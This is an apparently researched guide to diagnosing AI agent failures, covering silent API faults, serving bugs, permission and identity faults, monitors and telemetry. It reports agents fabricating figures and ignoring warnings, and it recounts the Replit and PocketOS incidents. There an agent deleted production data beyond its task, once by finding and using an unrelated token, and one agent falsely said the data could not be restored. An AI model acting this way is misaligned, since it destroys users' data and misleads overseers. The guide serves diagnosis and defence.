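Agents fabricated answers two and a half times as often after receiving partial data as after being denied permission. A denial usually stopped them from finding the answer, but in most cases they admitted that they hadn't found it.

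"Fabricated" is a harsh label for some of these answers. In one run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. It had correctly added up the rows it received, but the tool had returned only half of them. An investigator who reads "fabrication" in a report might conclude that the model invented the number, when the first error was in the tool. The grading does not distinguish this case from one where the model states a figure found in no tool result, which is a different mistake.

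Kaynar and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first sees them, without retrying or raising a doubt, and bases its answer on them. They tested this explanation by breaking the same tool call at the same point and changing only the content it returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, about 20% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. The returned content therefore affects how often agents fabricate answers, although the smallest model's rates were close, at 37% for partial data and 33% for denial.

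Agents also rarely questioned the data, which is another sign of silent ingestion. In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. It is unclear whether repeating it more often would have helped, because these faults persisted and too few agents tried.

Reasoning in text before acting gave the agents some protection. Removing this step raised the rate of fabricated answers after partial data from 38% to 52%. Telling agents never to fabricate a value made no useful difference for this fault (40%), since an agent cannot report missing data it has not noticed.

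The researchers also tested a monitor, a second and stronger language model that watches the agent after an error appears and can send it corrections. Before the agent submits a final answer, separate code checks whether the stated values occur in the tool results and recalculates simple totals. Across all nine faults, the monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of fabricated ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. It added an average of 6.4 model calls per run. For one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

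The monitor helped least when the agent received partial data, which was also when fabricated answers were most common. Their rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, because a shortened result shows no error. The code that checks the answer has a similar weakness, because a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received.

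It is unclear how well these rates apply to current agents. The four models tested were DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 3.1, none of them among the strongest available by late 2026. Their results also differed greatly, with DeepSeek-V4 fabricating answers in 5.5% of all faulted runs and the smaller Llama in 25.9%. Kaynar and colleagues argue that the type of fault matters more than the model, but in their own analysis the fault explains about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%. Most of the variation comes from other sources, such as differences between the tasks. The finding most likely to hold for newer models is that partial data are the most dangerous fault, since this was true for all four models, and even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 27% of runs with partial data.

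### Checking a response against other responses

A truncated or unfiltered response can be internally consistent, so a useful check has to make a further request to the API. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026), the harness tests each result against invariants, which are relationships that must hold if the API works correctly.

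Their main invariant applies to counts. Let F be a search with several conditions, let Cₖ be one of them, and let F₋ₖ be the same search without that condition. If N is the number of matches the API reports, then

N(F) + N(F₋ₖ and not Cₖ) = N(F₋ₖ)

Suppose the refund agent's shop received 1,000 orders this month, 40 of them from Ireland. A search for Irish orders and a search for non-Irish orders should report 40 and 960, which add up to 1,000. If the API ignores the country in both searches, it reports 1,000 each time, and the sum is 2,000. The mismatch shows that the API did not apply the condition, even though nobody knows the true count. The harness repeats the test for each condition, using two extra queries each time.

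When an API returns records, the harness can test whether each one matches the filter, which would have caught the order system that ignored the order number. The harness can also change a filter's value and see whether the result changes, or compare the parameter names in a request with the API's published list.

Dip and colleagues tested whether real services need such checks by sending deliberate mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Eleven failed silently on at least one kind of mistake. Ten ignored a wrongly named filter and returned the unfiltered count. In the largest error, the chemistry database ChEMBL returned 2,921,148 matches instead of 4,225. The tests did not measure how often agents make such mistakes.

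The researchers measured the benefit on a test service with 400 invented records and six kinds of fault that recurred on every call. They compared an unguarded agent, an agent that received a warning after a failed check, and a system called SilentGuard, in which the harness withholds the suspect count. The figures are averages over seven models whose weights anyone can download.

| Measure | No guard | Warning | SilentGuard |
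|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, with a fault | 74.0% | 70.1% | 1.7% |
| Correct answers, with a fault | 16.4% | 14.1% | 2.4% |
| No count given, with a fault | 9.6% | 15.9% | 95.8% |
| Correct answers, without a fault | 84.9% | 86.3% | 84.9% |
| Time per faulted run | 9.2 s | 26.9 s | 18.9 s |
| Model tokens per faulted run | 3,183 | 8,299 | 9,055 |

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers almost entirely by withholding answers, and it also blocks most of the answers that would have been right despite the fault. That tradeoff makes sense for a drug-safety count, where a wrong figure may do harm, but not where a rough answer is better than nothing. SilentGuard also roughly doubles the time of a faulted run and nearly triples the number of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which providers charge for.

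Most agents reported the suspect count even after the harness warned them that it had failed a check. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell to an average of 18.2%, ranging from 0% to 59% across models. An agent that ignores a clear warning has contributed to the failure, so an investigator should record a fault in both the API and the agent. This doesn't apply to an agent that received only the false count, because it had no warning to act on.

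Silent ingestion is unlikely to be confined to the older and smaller models that Kaynar and colleagues tested. Three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, tested without a guard, gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of faulted runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, even though it was the most accurate of the three when there was no fault. SilentGuard reduced the average rate from 70.2% to 0.5%.

Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real public APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. The simplest check, comparing parameter names against the published list, did just as well alone, with 21.0% wrong. It rejects the bad name before the call and returns an error, so the agent can correct its request instead of giving up.

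All these checks can miss faults. On six new kinds of fault that the researchers wrote after they had finalized the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. An API that makes the same mistake in every query can pass the count test. The test can also raise a false alarm if some records have no value for the field, because an order with no recorded country may appear in neither the Irish nor the non-Irish count. Live totals can change between the first query and the check.

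### Faults in model serving

An agent usually calls the model itself through an API, and a provider runs that model on large groups of servers. Faults in those servers can worsen the answers or make calls fail even though the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. People then tend to say the model has become less intelligent.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, that share rose to 16% in the worst hour. Routing tended to keep users on the same server, so someone sent to the wrong one was likely to stay there. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during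 this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

The second fault was an incorrect setting that gave a high probability to words that should have been unlikely. It put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions and obvious errors in code.

The third fault was in the step that chooses each token. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software then picks from the most probable ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find those tokens, and a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results. The software could therefore leave out the right token even when the model had given it the highest probability. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

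Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Rare faults are also hard to catch by sampling. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, a test of 78 questions will contain fewer than one affected request on average.

Running the same prompts and settings on another host can help separate a serving fault from a fault in the model's weights. If the answers are good on one host and bad on the other, the serving system is more likely to be the cause than the model. Two of the three faults, for example, did not affect Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude, and the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of its Sonnet 4 requests.

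Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces similar complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the harness (the software around the model) and reports that the API and the serving layer were unaffected. The first change lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The third was an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced performance by 3% in one evaluation. Users described these harness faults in much the same way as the serving faults of 2025. Calling the API directly with the full conversation and the original settings would have helped to tell the two kinds of fault apart, since a direct call bypasses the harness.

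When a serving fault does raise an error, the error can be wrong. On June 2, 2026, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rejected requests with code 429 for about 50 minutes although the users had not exceeded their limits. OpenAI (2026) explains that a configuration change made an internal service open connections repeatedly and use up shared capacity. This disrupted the system that supports rate limiting, and Codex treated ordinary requests as excessive. A harness that follows the usual rule for a 429, to wait and retry, would have kept waiting for the quota to reset, although it had not run out. techtrenches.dev, a newsletter for software practitioners, recommends waiting only when the caller can link the error to its own usage. A burst of unexplained 429s across several accounts is a reason to investigate and send the traffic elsewhere.

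Ordinary outages can also damage an agent's work, because one task may require many model calls. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records an error rate of around 10% for all Sonnet and Opus models during part of June 16, and its *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports elevated errors on November 27. At a 10% error rate, if failures were independent, a task with 20 calls would have a 12% chance of completing every call. One retry for each failed call would raise that to about 82%. If the harness handles a failed call badly, for example by dropping that step and carrying on, the user may see an incomplete answer and no sign of the outage.

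Organisations that run open models on their own servers have to deal with these faults themselves. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 705 failures that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported on GitHub. It traced 45.7% to the software and hardware environment and 25.4% to the users' configuration. Most were crashes, which are hard to mistake for poor reasoning. When the program kept running but produced wrong output, a characteristic cause was the tokenizer, which converts text into the units a model processes. The reports date from before late April 2025, so the proportions may have changed, and they cover only failures that users chose to report.

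### Symptoms and checks

An engineer can run most of the following checks by repeating the suspect call outside the agent. This is safe for calls that only read data, but a repeated refund or booking may take effect twice.

| Symptom | Likely API cause | Check that separates it from model error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports that no records exist | The API does not recognise a value and returns an empty list | Search with a value known to match. If records appear, look up the agent's value in the API's description: the model is at fault if the description listed the accepted values and the model used another. If nothing appears, check the account's access |
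| A count is far too high, or the records are irrelevant | The API ignored a filter | Change the filter's value, then remove it. If the result never changes, the API is ignoring the filter |
| A total is too low, but the arithmetic is right | The API returned only part of the data | Compare the number of records received with the total the API reports, and request the next page |
| The results are close to the request but not what the user asked for | The API's description leaves out an accepted value | Compare the user's words with the values in the call, and ask the vendor for the full list |
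| A figure appears in no tool result | An earlier call failed or came back empty | Search the tool results for the figure and for the values needed to calculate it. If they are absent, the model invented it, though the failed call may have prompted it |
| Answers become worse for many users at once, or contain stray characters | A fault in model serving | Send the same prompts, with the same settings, directly to the API and to a second host. Repeat them many times, because the fault may be rare |
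| The agent stops with "too many requests" | A faulty rate limiter | Compare the caller's recorded usage with its quota, and test another account |

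## Identity and policy faults that look like bad judgement

An API that works correctly can still return an empty list if the caller's account has too little access. An account can also have more access than its task needs, or a request can run under someone else's account.

### Too little access

Most agents present a token, a string of characters that software uses in place of a password. Each token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "read orders". When a token has expired or lacks the scope the request needs, the server should reject the request with a status code.

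*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding et al., 2022), the specification of the protocol that web APIs use, defines the relevant status codes. A 401 means the request lacks valid credentials, and the caller may try again with new ones. A 403 means the server understood the request but refuses to fulfil it, so the caller should not automatically repeat it with the same credentials. A 404 means the server found nothing at that address or will not disclose that something exists there.

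An explicit refusal does the least harm. MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, gives a sample response with the message "Deleting users requires the 'admin' role." An agent can pass this message on, and Kaynar and colleagues found that agents usually admitted failure after a denial. But a 403 alone doesn't prove that a permission is missing, because a server may refuse for reasons unrelated to credentials.

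Fielding and colleagues also allow a server to answer 404 instead of 403 to hide a record's existence. If a server returned 403 for every private project, an outsider could guess names and learn from the replies which projects exist. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, therefore returns 404 for private repositories when a request isn't properly authenticated, according to its *Troubleshooting the REST API*.

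The same guide lists other causes of a 404, including three identity faults (an expired token, a missing scope and a token owner without the necessary rights) and two errors that could be the model's (a typo in the address and a trailing slash). In each case, the agent may tell a developer that her repository does not exist while she has it open in another window. She will probably conclude that the model is hallucinating.

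A missing scope can also shorten the list of tools an agent receives, which MCP permits. GitHub's MCP server reads the scopes of an older type of token at start-up and hides every tool that those scopes do not cover (GitHub, 2026). With a newer type of token, the server shows all the tools and the API rejects forbidden calls. The same missing permission can therefore make one agent claim that it has no way to close an issue and make another report an error. Okta's *Scope-based tool loading* describes similar behaviour in the company's own server, which silently removes tools that the scopes do not cover, so the transcript contains no failed call for an engineer to find.

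Row-level filters, which restrict the rows of a database table that each account can read or change, are even harder to notice. *Row Level Security*, a guide from the database hosting company Supabase, compares such a rule to an extra condition on every query. If no row meets the condition, the database returns an ordinary empty list. Supabase's *Why is my select returning an empty data array* gives an unmet rule as the usual cause when the table contains data. The call may also have been made without a signed-in user, which can happen if the harness fails to attach the user's token.

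Writes can fail just as silently. *Row Security Policies*, part of the manual for the PostgreSQL database, gives an example in which a user named Alice tries to change the administrator's name. The database returns "UPDATE 0", meaning that no rows changed, but raises no error. An agent that checks only for errors could tell Alice that it had made the change. When Alice tries to delete rows, which she has no permission to do at all, the database returns the error "permission denied".

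PostgreSQL has a setting that raises an error whenever a row security rule would filter a query's results. The manual recommends it for backups, where silently omitted rows could be disastrous, and an engineer can also use it to check whether a rule caused an agent's suspicious empty list. Supabase suggests turning row security off to see whether the records appear. That test belongs on a copy of the database, because on a live table it would expose every row to any account with general access to the table.

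### Too much access and the Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with the AI agent of Replit, a platform for writing and running software. He declared a code freeze, a period without changes, and repeated it in eleven all-caps warnings. After nine days of work, the agent nevertheless deleted the app's production database, which, according to SaaStr, held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself.

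When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model composes such an explanation after the event, in answer to a question that may already contain an accusation. This agent had also been wrong about the backups. SaaStr's account does not explain why the queries returned nothing.

The agent could reach live data because the app had only one database. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production at the time, and SaaStr admits that it never suspected this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post that NDTV reproduced that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible.

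Lack of access to documentation may also partly explain the agent's false claim about recovery, which SaaStr called a lie. According to TechTarget, Masad said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and SaaStr agrees that it could not read Replit's documentation on backups. But the agent could still have answered that it did not know.

Masad announced several changes within days. Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases, improved its tools for restoring data, gave the agent access to the documentation and started work on a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

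According to Replit's documentation, the agent currently cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. It can still change production indirectly by deleting a column from the development database, because publishing the app applies that change to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so this protection depends on the user reading the warning.

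Either separate databases or an agent that obeyed the freeze would have prevented the loss. Replit's main repair was to separate the databases, which protects users even if a later model also ignores an instruction.

### The PocketOS token

A wrongly scoped credential led to a similar loss at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the event to April 24, 2026, and Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion request. The volume held the production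 database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had account scope, the broadest available, which covers everything in a customer's account. He adds that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

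Crane disputes that narrower tokens existed and wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unrestricted access. In a statement quoted in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, he gave the same account of the token's purpose and said PocketOS would never have stored it if it had known what the token could do. Both sides agree that a token meant for domain changes could delete a production database, which is the most important fact for diagnosis.

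If Abdelwahab is right about the available scopes, a token limited to staging would have stopped this request. A narrower token for production might not have. The workspace and project tokens he describes limit where a caller can act, but he mentions no limit on what it can do there. A token meant for changing the production app's domains might therefore also have worked for deleting the app's data.

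The model also contributed. Nobody had given the agent that token for its task, and it later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent's first obstacle was a credential that did not work. An agent that lacks access may look for another way in, so an investigator who finds an excessive permission should also ask what the agent was trying to get around.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway later recovered the database. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API could now be undone for 48 hours.

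### The wrong identity

Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API treated the agent's request like any command from a person or an automated script. The token identified only PocketOS's account, so the API could not determine who or what was using the token.

Hunt (2026), in *The Hard Part of Agentic AI Is Authority, Not Accuracy*, separates the question of who may start an agent from the question of what authority the agent holds when it calls a tool. Hunt, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Caylent, considers confusing the two one of the most common sources of exposure he sees. When they are confused, the agent silently inherits all the permissions of the person who started it, as Kiro reportedly did at AWS, and can act faster and more often than that person would.

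Inherited credentials can also make an agent look inconsistent. Suppose the online shop's staff use the refund agent under their own logins. A supervisor in Dublin asks for order 70418 and gets it. A colleague in Madrid, whose login covers only Spanish orders, asks for the same order and gets "no order found". The model wrote the same query both times, but the order system ran it under two different accounts. The two employees may conclude that the model gives random answers.

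A shared service account creates the opposite problem, because different callers appear under one name. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a fictional training exercise, shows how this can mislead a team. In it, a hotel-booking company runs a support agent called Harbor with one credential that can read and change every customer's data. Company policy requires credentials to be replaced every ninety days, but nobody put Harbor's on the list for replacement.

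In the exercise, Harbor's account makes 214 changes across 19 customers overnight. An engineer learns that the model provider released an update the previous evening, and a colleague starts preparing to roll back to the old version. But the API's access log shows that somebody used the same credential earlier that night, from a network address outside the agent's own, to export guest records through a function Harbor had never called. This makes the update a less likely cause, and it means that the name "Harbor" in the change log identifies only the credential, not who used it. The team also finds that the API returns every customer's data if a request omits the customer's identifier, so an outsider and a software fault both remain possible causes. The exercise doesn't show how often this happens.

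In the third form of wrong identity, the agent uses its own account correctly but acts for someone who isn't entitled to the result. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone app that has no permission to read the phone's location but gets it through the system settings app, which has that permission.

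The refund agent could become a confused deputy if a customer asked it to refund both her own order and her neighbour's to her card. The order system would check only that the agent may issue refunds, then pay both. In the transcript, the model would look gullible. A more suspicious model would refuse more often, but the order system would still not check whether the customer had any right to her neighbour's order. The fix is to pass the customer's identity along the delegation chain and have the order system check it. The same fault can occur between agents, when one that may only read messages asks another that may make payments to send money.

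Ji and colleagues offer a precise test for actions of this kind. Let T_q be the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil a user's request q. An action τ is a privilege escalation if

τ ∉ T_q

For a legitimate refund, T_q contains one order search and one payment, so the payment for the neighbour's order falls outside it. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a system often cannot determine T_q in advance. An investigator's job is easier because she can list the necessary actions after the failure and compare them with what the agent did.

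Their defence also rests on the assumption that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them. According to Crane's account, the PocketOS agent exceeded its task without any attacker involved. An action outside T_q is therefore evidence that the agent had more authority than its task needed, but not that an attack occurred.

### Faults in the rules

Two rules can each work as written and still produce a result that nobody intended. PostgreSQL divides its row rules into permissive ones, P, of which a row must satisfy at least one, and restrictive ones, R, all of which it must satisfy:

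visible = (P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ …) ∧ R₁ ∧ R₂ ∧ …

In the manual's example, a permissive rule lets the administrator see every row of a table, and a restrictive rule added later requires the administrator to connect from the machine running the database. An administrator who connects over a network then gets no rows and no error. An agent using that account over a network would report that the table is empty. An engineer who checked only the first rule would conclude that the agent had full access and might blame the model.

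Rules can also differ depending on how a request is made. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours when a person made them through the dashboard but carried them out immediately when they came through the API. Someone who knew only the dashboard would have had good reason to think deletions were reversible.

A stale rule is one that a system still applies after someone has changed it. If the refund shop raises its automatic limit from €50 to €100 but one of its two policy servers keeps the old version, the agent will approve an €80 refund on one attempt and refuse it on the next. To the customer, the model seems inconsistent. GitHub's hidden tools carry a similar risk, because the server reads the token's scopes only at start-up and may not show a tool whose scope is granted later.

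Stale data can let a request through as well as block it. The PostgreSQL manual describes an administrator who lowers a user's privilege level and, in the same transaction, writes new secret text into a row. If the user's query is already waiting for that row, the database can check the old privilege level and then return the new text. If an investigator reran the query minutes later, the database would correctly refuse it, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent had obtained the text some other way.

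Some rules exist only in the prompt. Hunt describes instructions such as "Never delete data without confirmation" as suggestions to a language model, because nothing outside the model enforces them. Lemkin's code freeze was one such rule, and SaaStr found that Replit's architecture gave it no way to enforce a freeze. At PocketOS, the agent later quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, when explaining what it had done. The agent had made the deletion through Railway's API, so a model could have followed the exact wording of that rule and still made the call. When a model breaks a rule in its prompt, the model is at fault, but so is a deployment that relied on the prompt to prevent serious damage.

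Approval rules can fail even when software enforces them. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that users authorise a task, systems check single operations, and harm appears in the combined outcome. An approval record could list 47 permitted steps without showing their combined effect. For example, if a shop requires a person's approval for refunds above €200, its agent could pay one customer €150 ten times, a total of €1,500, without breaking the rule. Hunt recommends limits on the total effect of a run, such as the money spent or the number of rows changed.

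Huang's example of the Replit deletion fits the argument poorly. Deleting live data during a freeze is a single operation that an ordinary check could have blocked, and SaaStr's account doesn't describe a series of approvals. At PocketOS, one request caused the damage. These incidents support stronger checks on individual operations. The case for checking combined outcomes relies for now on reasoning like the refund example.

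### Log entries that expose the fault

Another system's log can often show which of these faults occurred. In a 2021 post on GitHub's community forum, *404s for any authed request on REST API*, a developer described an error whose visible message was only "Not Found". The response's headers, the lines of technical information sent with it, listed the scopes the token held and the scope the request needed. The token had the right scope, so the cause had to be something else, such as the owner's own rights or a mistake in the address. For newer tokens, GitHub provides a header that lists the required permissions. A harness that passes on only the message loses this evidence.

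| Fault | How it appears to the user | Revealing log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Expired token | The agent cannot find a record or finish a task | A 401, or a 404 at a time later than the token's expiry |
| Missing scope | The agent denies that a record exists | A 403 or 404 whose headers list a required scope that the token lacks |
| Hidden tool | The agent claims it cannot do something, or uses a poor substitute | The tool list sent to the model, with the expected tool absent, beside the scopes read at start-up |
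| Row-level filter | The agent reports no records, or a change that never happened | A query that returned or changed zero rows under the agent's account, followed by a row-security error when an engineer repeats it with filtering disallowed |
| Too much access | The agent does something drastic and unrelated to its task | A successful call outside the credential's purpose, such as a domain token deleting a volume |
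| Inherited user credentials | Answers vary with the person asking, or a person appears to have done what the agent did | The person's account on a request whose time and content match a tool call in the harness's log |
| Shared service account | The agent appears to have acted without a request | A call under the agent's credential from an unfamiliar address, with no matching tool call |
| Confused deputy | The agent grants a request it should have refused | A permitted action that names both the requester and the agent's account, where the requester has no right to the record |
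| Conflicting rules | An account with full access finds nothing | A policy decision that lists every rule applied, with one allowing the request and another blocking it |
| Stale rule | The agent allows a request once and refuses it the next time | A policy decision whose version number differs from the version in force at that moment |
| Rule only in the prompt | The agent ignores a clear instruction | A successful forbidden action with no policy decision recorded for it |
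| Approval of single operations | Many reasonable steps end in a large loss | A series of "allow" decisions under one task number, whose total exceeds what anyone approved |

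## Recording evidence from every layer

The log entries that expose these faults come from different systems, and an investigator can use them only if someone arranged to keep them before the failure. Telemetry is the logs, measurements and traces that a running system emits. A team that records only the conversation with the model will have little evidence about the other layers.

### The record of one action

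The hypothetical record below covers the refund agent's search for order 70418, in the case where the agent's account cannot read Irish orders.

| Item | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and time | Trace 4bf9…4736, step 3, 30 November 2026, 14:03:07 UTC | Harness |
| Model version | Requested "shop-model", answered by "shop-model-2026-10-14" | Harness |
| Prompt version | Refund prompt 31, with tools for order search, archive search and refunds | Harness |
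| Tool arguments | Order search, number 70418 | Harness |
| Raw response | Status 200, empty list | Harness |
| Agent identity | Account "refund-agent", credential 9 | Order system |
| Delegation chain | Customer 2291 → refund agent → order system | Identity service |
| Token scope | Read orders, Spain and Portugal only | Identity service |
| Policy version and decision | Policy 14, rule 3: allow | Policy service |
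| Downstream effect | No rows returned after the region filter, no refund created | Order system |

The order number matches the customer's message, the tool list includes the archive search, and the policy allowed the call. But the token's scope doesn't include Ireland, so the fault is in the identity layer. The other three causes would have left different evidence. A typing mistake would have put 70481 in the tool arguments, an ignored filter would have filled the raw response with other people's orders, and a hidden tool would have been missing from the tool list.

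The harness should log both the model name it requested and the version that answered, because a provider can serve a dated version under a general name. Prompts need version numbers too, because changing them can affect performance even when the model stays the same. For example, Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short made Claude Code perform worse.

The raw response is what the API sent, before the harness trims or rewrites it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an assistant whose evening digest failed two days running with the message "502: Bad Gateway". A backup model provider's free quota had run out, and the provider's response gave that reason. Three programs then handled the error in turn, each passing on less of it, until the alert contained nothing anyone could act on. The harness should also save the exact text it sent to the model, since a difference between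 the two copies points to a harness fault.

The credential entry should be an identifier and never the token itself, which anyone with access to the log could use.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a smaller record for calls between agents. It holds the identities of both agents, the scopes, the timing, any error code and an outcome of "completed", "failed" or "rejected". The refund agent's search would count as "completed". To expose a silent failure, the record must also include what happened in the system the agent acted on, such as the number of rows returned or the amount paid.

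### Joining records with a trace identifier

Four systems wrote the refund agent's record, so an investigator needs a way to find the entries that belong together. A trace is the linked record of one task, and a span is one timed operation within it. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a line of text called traceparent that programs attach to their requests:

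`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first part is the format version. The second is the trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole task. The third identifies the caller's current span, and the last shows whether the caller may have recorded the request.

The harness creates the trace identifier when the customer's message arrives. When it calls the order system, it sends the trace identifier and the identifier of its own span. The order system logs both, starts a new span, and calls the database with the same trace identifier and the identifier of its new span. An investigator can search every log for the trace identifier and use the span identifiers to work out which operation called which.

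The W3C standard covers web requests, and other protocols need their own way to carry the same text. The Model Context Protocol by convention puts it in a message field called `_meta`. Developers have to set this up. According to Langfuse, which makes tracing software, the agent and the tool server produce separate traces by default.

### Where the join breaks

An outside vendor may ignore the trace identifier or replace it with a new one. W3C permits replacing it when a request crosses to an external service, because a shared identifier lets an outsider link several requests to one transaction. The harness should therefore save the vendor's own request number, which the vendor's support staff can look up.

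**Shared accounts.** *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent uses a person's credential, every downstream log shows that person. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, adds that different delegations can leave identical logs. For example, if two agents share an account, the entry "refund-service read order 70418" doesn't show which agent read the order or who gave it the task. A trace identifier can distinguish the two agents if the order system stores it, but it doesn't prove who made the call, because any caller can copy or invent one.

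**Sampling.** Recording every request is expensive, so many systems keep only some of them. If n systems each keep a fraction p of requests independently, the fraction of tasks with a complete trace is

pⁿ

If four systems each independently keep one request in ten, only one task in 10,000 has a complete trace. If the first system decides and the others follow its flag, one task in ten has a complete trace, but W3C treats the flag as a recommendation, so a receiving system may ignore it. A system can also wait until requests finish and keep those that were slow or failed. This works for crashes and timeouts but tends to discard silent failures, which look like quick successes. For agents, it is safer to record every policy decision and every change to data, and sample only routine reads.

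**Clock differences.** Suppose the order system's clock runs two seconds ahead of the policy service's, and a new policy took effect at 14:03:06. The order system logs a search at 14:03:07, which looks as if it came under the new policy. By the policy service's clock it happened at 14:03:05, under the old one. Engineers can estimate the difference between two clocks from a single call:

θ = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

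The caller sends the request at t₁ and receives the reply at t₄, while the server receives the request at t₂ and replies at t₃, each by its own clock. If the four times are 10.00, 12.05, 12.15 and 10.20 seconds, the clock offset θ is 2.00 seconds, so the server's clock is about two seconds ahead. This estimate assumes that the request and the reply take equally long to travel. Where one operation called another, the span identifiers give their order without any clock.

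**Asynchronous jobs.** An API may accept a refund immediately but pay it overnight in a batch with hundreds of others. The agent's trace ends in success, and if the bank then rejects the payment, the failure appears in the batch job's trace instead. Storing the original trace identifier with each queued refund, and logging it again when the payment runs, links the two traces.

Saved conversations cause the same problem. In Wu's assistant, a monitoring program's alert ended up in the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software design, and the model replied that it had received a follow-up task and told the user to change a security setting. A trace that began with the user's question would not include the program that wrote the alert. The harness can make such messages traceable by saving the source of every message with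 its text.

### What the telemetry standards leave out

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of fields such as the model and the tool call, so that different products can read one another's records.

These conventions are still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post from a company that sells software for routing model calls, OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and on August 21 they had the status "Development" and no official release. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for evidence of agent runs, reports that there was still no release on August 28 and that the field for the model provider was renamed. A search that uses only the new name will miss older records, so a team should log the version of the conventions it follows.

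The table compares the evidence needed for diagnosis with the fields in *Gen AI*, the attribute list OpenTelemetry published before the move. The new repository may contain more fields.

| Evidence | Field in the list | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Requested model and answering model | None for this purpose |
| Prompt version | Prompt name and text of the instructions | No version number for the prompt |
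| Tool arguments | Arguments of the call | Off unless a developer opts in |
| Raw response | Result of the call | Off by default, and only for successful calls |
| Agent identity | Agent's identifier, name and version | Identifies the software but not the credential it used |
| Delegation chain | None | |
| Token scope | None | |
| Policy version and decision | None | |
| Downstream effect | None | The system acted on has to record it |

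OpenTelemetry once had a general field for the scopes in a user's token, but its *Enduser* page now lists the field as removed, with no replacement. The limit on tool results matters too, because the response to a rejected call may name the missing permission. A developer can partly make up for the missing prompt version by changing the agent's version number whenever the prompt changes.

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a company newsletter, attributes the pattern to the conventions' purpose, which is to help developers find bugs. Developers need to know which software ran, while an auditor needs to know who authorised it and under what limits. People investigating agent failures need both kinds of information.

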